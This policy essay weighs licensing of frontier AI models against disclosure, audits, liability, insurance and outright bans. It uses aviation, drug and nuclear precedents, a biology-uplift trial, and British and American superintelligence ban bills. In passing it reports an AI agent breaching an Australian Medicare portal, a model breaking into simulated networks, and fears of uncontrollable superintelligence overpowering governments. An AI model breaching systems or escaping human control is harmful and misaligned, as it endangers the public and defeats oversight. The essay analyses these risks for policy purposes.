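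One of the inquiries, by a committee that the transportation secretary had appointed, concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system was effective, and recommended improving delegation instead of ending it. The FAA could hardly end delegation, since it would have to hire thousands of engineers to replace the company's. In December 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the employees who act on its behalf, and made it an offence for their supervisors to interfere with their work.

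AI developers have more freedom than Boeing had. Boeing's engineers applied published federal standards, and the FAA could refuse to certify the aircraft. OpenAI applied its own standard to GPT-6 Astra, and no licensing law required anyone else's approval. Developers also often make a model more capable after the first tests, much as Boeing made MCAS more powerful. A law that relies on a developer's staff should at least require them to report every such change to the regulator, and should protect them as Congress now protects Boeing's employees.

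The regulator also needs enough staff to understand what developers tell it. The FAA had about one person for every 33 at Boeing and had overseen the industry for sixty years, but it still missed the danger. CAISI has agreements with five developers, and its $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 technical staff.

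## The case for requiring permission, premise by premise

A testing body big enough to judge frontier models would cost far more than the United States spends on one now, and a veto over releases would cost developers and users time. The case for accepting these costs has six premises:

1. Some models could cause very grave harm.
2. Nobody can undo that harm, or compensate for it, after release.
3. Checks before release would catch enough of it.
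4. Developers will not hold back enough by themselves.
5. A public veto does better than disclosure, audit, liability or insurance.
6. The gain outweighs delay, market concentration and lost openness.

Opponents of licensing rarely deny all six premises. Some accept that AI is dangerous but expect courts and auditors to handle the danger better than a licensing office would. People who want to prohibit the most powerful systems object to licensing because they doubt that any check could show such a system to be safe.

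### Some models could cause very grave harm

The evidence is strongest for hacking. Sexton wrote in August that catastrophic outcomes were still theoretical, but that the capabilities that could lead to them, especially in hacking, already existed. AISI has since reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage without AI, so a model that made such attacks easier to carry out could readily cause the $1 billion of damage that several bills treat as catastrophic.

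Some of the people who build these models fear much worse. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models with what people want, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. His estimate is a personal judgement, made with good knowledge of the technology, and no experiment could safely confirm it.

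For biological weapons, the best experiment so far is more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. One group of 77 had access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which normally screen out dangerous requests.

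The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source.

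Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% grew the cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have been no help, or it may have more than doubled the success rate.

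The trial's main limit is that few people finished. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the DNA task was easier than real work of this kind, so the trial can't show what a beginner could do alone.

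The models are also out of date. Most participants' work relied on systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and no comparable public trial appears to have used 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, give a historical reason for doubt. In 2010 the creation of a cell with a synthetic genome led to a congressional hearing and to fears that amateurs would build bioweapons at home, but those fears did not come true. They also examined a widely reported MIT exercise in which students without scientific training got chatbots to suggest how someone might start a pandemic, and found that browsing Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers. They conclude that governments might do more good by policing the laboratories and suppliers that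 an attacker would need.

That comparison involved the chatbots of 2023, which mostly supplied information, whereas the agents of 2026 can carry out long tasks. Even a modest effect could matter. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody releases an engineered disease that kills a million people. If AI made this 1.4 times as likely, it would cause 400 more expected deaths a year. The trial measured help with laboratory tasks, though, and the figure for a whole attack could be very different. Governments should police suppliers whether or not they license models, but policing suppliers doesn't help against hacking, which needs no laboratory.

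### Nobody can undo or compensate for the harm

This premise is plainly true of an epidemic, which would keep spreading after the developer switched the model off. No payment can compensate the dead, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company before it paid the survivors. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, either.

Many other harms are easier to repair. A company can rebuild its computer systems after an attack, and a developer can withdraw an online model within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. An opponent of licensing can therefore argue that a government should let people use an online model and suspend it if something goes wrong.

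But officials can suspend a model only after someone notices the problem. OpenAI took 55 days to record its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal. An attacker may also have obtained a working method from a model before the developer withdraws it, and can still use that method afterwards. The premise therefore supports requiring a licence to publish weights much more strongly than requiring one to run an online service, except where the online model could help cause something as hard to stop as an epidemic.

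### Checks would catch enough

Guha and colleagues doubt that regulators can write good tests for a general-purpose model. Car regulators can design crash tests to resemble real crashes, but people will find uses for a frontier model that nobody knew about when it was built.

Official tests might even make developers' own safety work worse. The online post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a fictional researcher who wants to keep investigating a model that has passed the standard checks. Her manager tells her that her job is to get models through those checks, although everyone at the company knows they're out of date. A real company that has to pass a test to earn revenue will probably move staff towards passing it.

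An imperfect check can still be worthwhile. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a check catches 60% of the dangerous ones but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. It would block three dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones. About 2.3% of the models that passed would be dangerous, compared with 5% without the check.

The benefit would disappear if people trusted official approval too much. In this example, two dangerous models reach the public instead of five. If approval made developers and customers so careless that each of those two did two and a half times as much damage, the public would be no better off. A regulator can reduce this danger by letting its testers investigate anything that worries them, even if it is not on the official list. Sexton similarly describes approval as an assessment, not a scientific fact.

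These percentages are invented, because nobody has a record of how well such checks predict harm. A government could start keeping one before it had a veto. Guha and colleagues suggest first trying regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. The Commerce Department's testing centre could list the models it would have blocked and, a year later, compare that list with what those models had done. Congress would then know much more about whether to give anyone a veto. It would still learn little about catastrophes, which are too rare to appear in a year of results.

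### Developers will not hold back enough

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, lists promises by the leading companies. Meta said it would "stop development" if it could no longer operate its technology safely, and OpenAI and Anthropic made similar commitments. ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the three leading developers have all retreated from their own safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is the clearest example.

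But Sanders's office goes too far when it claims that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to honour these promises. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, before his office made the claim, and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Anthropic said on 30 November it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. These are real sacrifices for companies that compete to release the best model.

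But it may take only one careless developer to cause a disaster. Suppose that six companies have equally dangerous models, and that each has a 90% chance of holding its model back. If they decide independently, the chance that all six do so is:

0.9<sup>6</sup> ≈ 53%

One company's caution also does little to slow the others. The day after Anthropic announced its delay, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, unveiled Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters. There is no sign that Ergo is dangerous, but Anthropic's delay would not have protected anyone if it were.

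The developers make this argument themselves. As Phillips reports, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that shared safety standards are essential to avoid putting more cautious companies at a competitive disadvantage. Guha and colleagues warn that large companies may also support rules that only they can afford to follow. Both can be true, so Congress can accept OpenAI's reasoning without letting OpenAI write the standards.

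### A veto does better than the alternatives

Guha and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, examine four kinds of regulation. For each, they ask whether anyone has the technology to comply and whether a government could enforce it. They also ask whether a rule might fail to reduce the harm it is aimed at, or might reduce that harm by sacrificing something else people value.

| Instrument | Technical problem | Problem for the government | What it may sacrifice |
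|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers may be unable to collect the required information | Officials need the expertise to check it | Money and effort, if the information proves useless |
| Registration | The criteria may not identify the risky models | Too many models, evasion, and overlap between agencies | Competition, if the requirements are heavy |
| Licensing | It's hard to set a standard without knowing how people will use the model | Too few experts, frequent updates, and developers abroad | Competition and openness |
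| Auditing | Auditors lack agreed criteria | Auditors may depend on the companies they audit | Money, especially for small companies |

They think licensing is likely to have more serious side effects than disclosure or registration. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, their summary of the paper, adds that setting up a licensing agency and its standards would take months or years.

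This is a good argument against creating a licence in a hurry, but it doesn't show that the alternatives would work. An audit needs a standard for acceptable risk just as a licence does. Auditing is also far from reliable in finance, even after decades of practice. The American board that oversees company auditors found deficiencies in about 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022. ARI notes that no established market for independent AI auditors exists yet, so the government would have to do this work at first. The government would also need its own power to act if private auditors failed.

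The most important difference between licensing and disclosure or audits is that a licensing authority can respond to a bad result by keeping the model off the market until the developer fixes the problem. Disclosure and audits rely on the developer, its customers or its investors to respond, and all of them may prefer to keep a useful model.

Many opponents of licensing would rather rely on liability, which lets developers release what they like but makes them pay for the damage. A company usually knows more about its own model than an official does, and liability gives it a financial reason to use that knowledge. Developers don't have to wait for approval, and no official can demand political favours in exchange for granting it. The Cato Institute commentary on the White House accord argues that audits would help courts tell recklessness from a true accident.

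Existing law covers some cases. A British taskforce found several ways people and businesses could be liable for harm from AI under English law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. One is strict liability under product rules, where the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better than safety regulation when companies understand the risks better than regulators do, and when running a regulator would be expensive. It works less well when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or would probably escape a lawsuit. Frontier developers understand their models best, which favours liability. But the damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything they own, and the victims of a biological attack might never learn which model had helped the attacker.

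Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $1 billion. A developer worth $100 billion can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than $100 million on a precaution that would remove the danger, although the precaution would be worth $1 billion to the public.

In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution. After a smaller accident, a court could add punitive damages for the uninsurable catastrophe the developer had risked. In this example, it could charge the developer $1 billion for the risk even if the accident had done only $10 million of damage. This would make developers take near misses like the attack on Hugging Face very seriously. But the judge or jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which opponents of licensing say regulators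 can't do.

Compulsory insurance could turn the same risk into a yearly premium and give insurers a reason to inspect their clients. But insurers have no past AI catastrophes to price from, and one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Nuclear power had a similar problem. Private insurers wouldn't cover a major accident, so in 1957 Congress passed a law that limited the industry's liability and now provides about $16 billion in cover. That is far less than the $190 billion or so that the Japanese government estimated in 2016 the Fukushima disaster would cost, so American reactors need a licence as well as insurance.

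An AI law could do the same. Liability would work best for ordinary harms that victims can trace to a developer, and licensing would be meant to prevent disasters that no developer could pay for. ARI argues that complying with federal rules shouldn't give developers immunity from lawsuits. This is sensible, because a developer that could still be sued would have a reason to fix a danger it knew about and the regulator had missed.

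### The gain outweighs the cost of approval

Drug regulation provides the best evidence on the benefits and harms of requiring approval. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but the FDA counted only 17 cases in the United States, where it had kept the drug off the market. Slow approval also keeps good medicines from patients. In 2005 Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster FDA reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most 56,000.

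This study compares slow approval with faster approval, so it doesn't show that patients would be better off without an approval requirement. Faster approval also has risks. The FDA now reviews drugs much faster than it did in the 1980s, but researchers cited by Guha and colleagues thought it might have saved some of the time by accepting weaker evidence. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before an official deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Strict deadlines for AI reviews could cause the same problem.

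Guha and colleagues also cite a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new medicine to market. Opponents of licensing would overstate the cost of regulation if they cited this whole figure, because it includes research and failed drugs, which a company would have to pay for even without a regulator.

Nuclear licensing shows how expensive and slow approval can be. NuScale, an American company, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on its application for one small reactor design. It applied at the end of 2016, and the regulator completed the certification in January 2023. Licensing isn't the only cause of delay, though. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were licensed in 2012, about four years after the application, but didn't start regular operation until 2023 and 2024. They cost more than $30 billion.

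No accident at an American commercial reactor is known to have killed anyone through radiation, but nobody can say how much of this is due to licensing. A regulator that blocks a safe reactor may also cause deaths, because nuclear power can replace fuels that pollute the air. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide, mainly in this way. The public will never learn who died because a reactor was blocked. Officials get blamed for accidents far more often than for missed benefits, which gives them a reason to be too cautious. AI regulators would have the same incentive.

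None of these figures can be transferred directly to AI, but the same trade-off applies. Suppose a review delays a model by 30 days, which costs its users $5 billion in lost benefits, and halves the chance that the model causes $1 trillion of damage. If *p* is the chance of that damage without a review, the review is worthwhile when:

0.5 × *p* × $1 trillion > $5 billion

This is true if *p* is above 1%. If officials finish in a week, the review is worthwhile if *p* is above about 0.23%. Somebody who agrees with Hubinger's estimate would accept a much longer delay, while somebody who puts the risk at one in a million would reject even the shortest review. Much of the dispute about licensing comes from this disagreement over risk, which better administration can't resolve.

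### Start-ups, China and open research

A licence costs a small company proportionately more than a large one. A $20 million application would add 2% to the budget of a model that costs $1 billion to train, but 50% to the budget of a $40 million model. *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* (2024), a blog post, argues that rules should favour new companies because AI is safer when power over it is more widely spread. Licensing only the most expensive models would spare most start-ups, but a start-up would still face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor to OpenAI or Anthropic. A government could reduce this disadvantage by paying for a company's first evaluation.

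The effect on competition with China depends on which activity needs permission. If a developer waits one month for each release licence but trains its next model in the meantime, the public gets each model one month late, and the delays don't accumulate. But if a developer needs permission to begin training, and can't prepare the application while it finishes the previous model, a one-month wait for each of four successive models could put it four months behind. Delays before internal use could also accumulate, because developers now use each model to help build its successor.

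A release licence would therefore do little to slow American research, but a development licence could slow it a lot. However, a development licence could also require companies to protect their weights better, and a Chinese company that stole the weights would gain far more than a month. Loesel fears that compulsory review would slow innovation and prefers voluntary testing, but voluntary testing doesn't protect weights at companies that refuse it.

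The conflict with open research is harder to avoid. Guha and colleagues point out that outsiders have long found security flaws by examining open software, and *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* credits the open-source community with most of the recent progress in AI safety. A regulator could let approved researchers study a restricted model, but people with unusual ideas might not get approval. Exempting models far below the frontier would preserve much more open research.

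Amazon's Ergo shows how an exemption could be broader than legislators expect. It uses only 55 billion of its parameters for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, Amazon would have needed to train it on about 300 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, six times as many as in the earlier example of a large training run. Ergo could therefore easily fall below the usual threshold despite its size. Exempting such models is good for open research, but it would weaken the protection if one turned out to be dangerous.

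### Free speech in the United States

American courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission before someone speaks. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the government couldn't require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing encryption software, because source code was speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in the meantime. A developer that wanted to publish weights could make a similar argument. Users could also claim a right to receive what a model writes.

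The government would answer that it was regulating what the software does rather than what it expresses. Another appeals court accepted this distinction in 2001, when it upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs. Weights are also harder to compare with speech than source code is, because a training process produces them and people can't read them. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, early in a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The Supreme Court has not settled whether model weights or chatbot output are protected speech.

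If a court treated a release licence as a restriction on speech, it might require major changes to the licence. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor had to decide quickly, get a prompt court ruling and prove that the film was unprotected. An AI licence normally requires the developer to prove that its model is safe, so the last condition would shift the burden of proof to the government. Courts demand less from permits that have nothing to do with content, so a licence based on tests of a model's hacking or biological capabilities would be much easier to defend than one that also judged its political answers.

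### The case for prohibition

Some people think licensing is much too weak. Miotti, the head of the non-profit ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing to prevent extinction by superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as fully autonomous AI that no human can control and that is powerful enough to outcompete humanity. If he is right, no developer could honestly pass a safety check, and an authority that could grant licenses would eventually come under enough commercial pressure to grant one.

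ControlAI drafted the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the bill as a first step towards an international agreement. The bill would ban developing, deploying or operating any system that could seriously damage British security by making the authorities powerless, according to Mondaq (2026). It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", resources that could help someone build such a system. Pinsent Masons adds that offenders could face large fines or prison.

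*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban, but the government said it wasn't the right approach. Parliament scheduled the next debate for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support.

The American proposal, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, goes further because it would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. It proposes prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It has not left committee, and Sanders plans to revive it in January (TechRadar,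 *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*).

The American bill also contains a licensing system. After the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop advanced models and approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A legislature can therefore combine prohibition and licensing by banning some systems outright and requiring a licence for the rest. A strict licence can also work as a temporary ban, since an authority can refuse every application if it sees no proof of control. The main difference is that officials can grant a licence once they are satisfied, but only the legislature can lift a statutory ban.

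No one could correct a mistaken approval of a system that could permanently overpower governments, which is a serious reason to prefer a ban on such systems. The harder problem is defining what to ban. The American definition includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might decide that this covers models already on sale. The British definition is narrower, but officials would have to judge whether a system could defeat the authorities without having seen it try. Either ban would need inspections during training, so it wouldn't entirely avoid the difficulties of testing.

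A national ban also leaves other countries free to continue. The British government made this objection when it rejected a proposal for emergency powers to shut down AI systems, saying that blocking access wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Miotti answers that countries should start with agreements between pairs of governments and deter everyone else. The same objection applies to a strict national licence, though it is weaker in the United States than in Britain because several leading developers are American.

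### What each instrument has to assume

A government can justify some policies without the whole argument. Reporting can help even if nobody can judge a model reliably, but a licence only works if someone can.

| Premise | Reporting duty | Release licence | Development licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave harm | Serious harm is enough | Needed, for harm after outsiders get access | Needed, for harm from theft, tests or internal use |
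| No remedy afterwards | Not needed, since reports can help people repair the damage | Needed, and strongest for open weights | Needed, and strongest for stolen weights |
| Effective checks | Officials only need to understand the reports | Tests must work on a finished model | Inspections and forecasts must work before the model exists |
| Too little restraint | Developers would keep important facts to themselves | Developers would release models too early | Developers would train or use models without enough protection |
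| Veto better than alternatives | Not needed | Needed | Needed, along with evidence that a release licence comes too late |
| Gain exceeds cost | Needed, but the cost is low | Needed, with a delay of weeks | Needed, with delays that may add up |

People who think liability works better than a veto can therefore still support a reporting duty, because victims need evidence to sue. People who distrust current tests can support it too, since the reports would help testers improve them.

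A release licence needs much more confidence in the tests, above all when a developer wants to publish a model's weights.

The attack on Hugging Face strengthens the case for a development licence, because it happened before OpenAI had released the model. But a licence that depends on forecasts of a model's future capabilities needs a science that hardly exists yet. A narrower licence, covering only the security of the weights and the containment of tests, would avoid most of this problem, because inspectors can check both before training begins.
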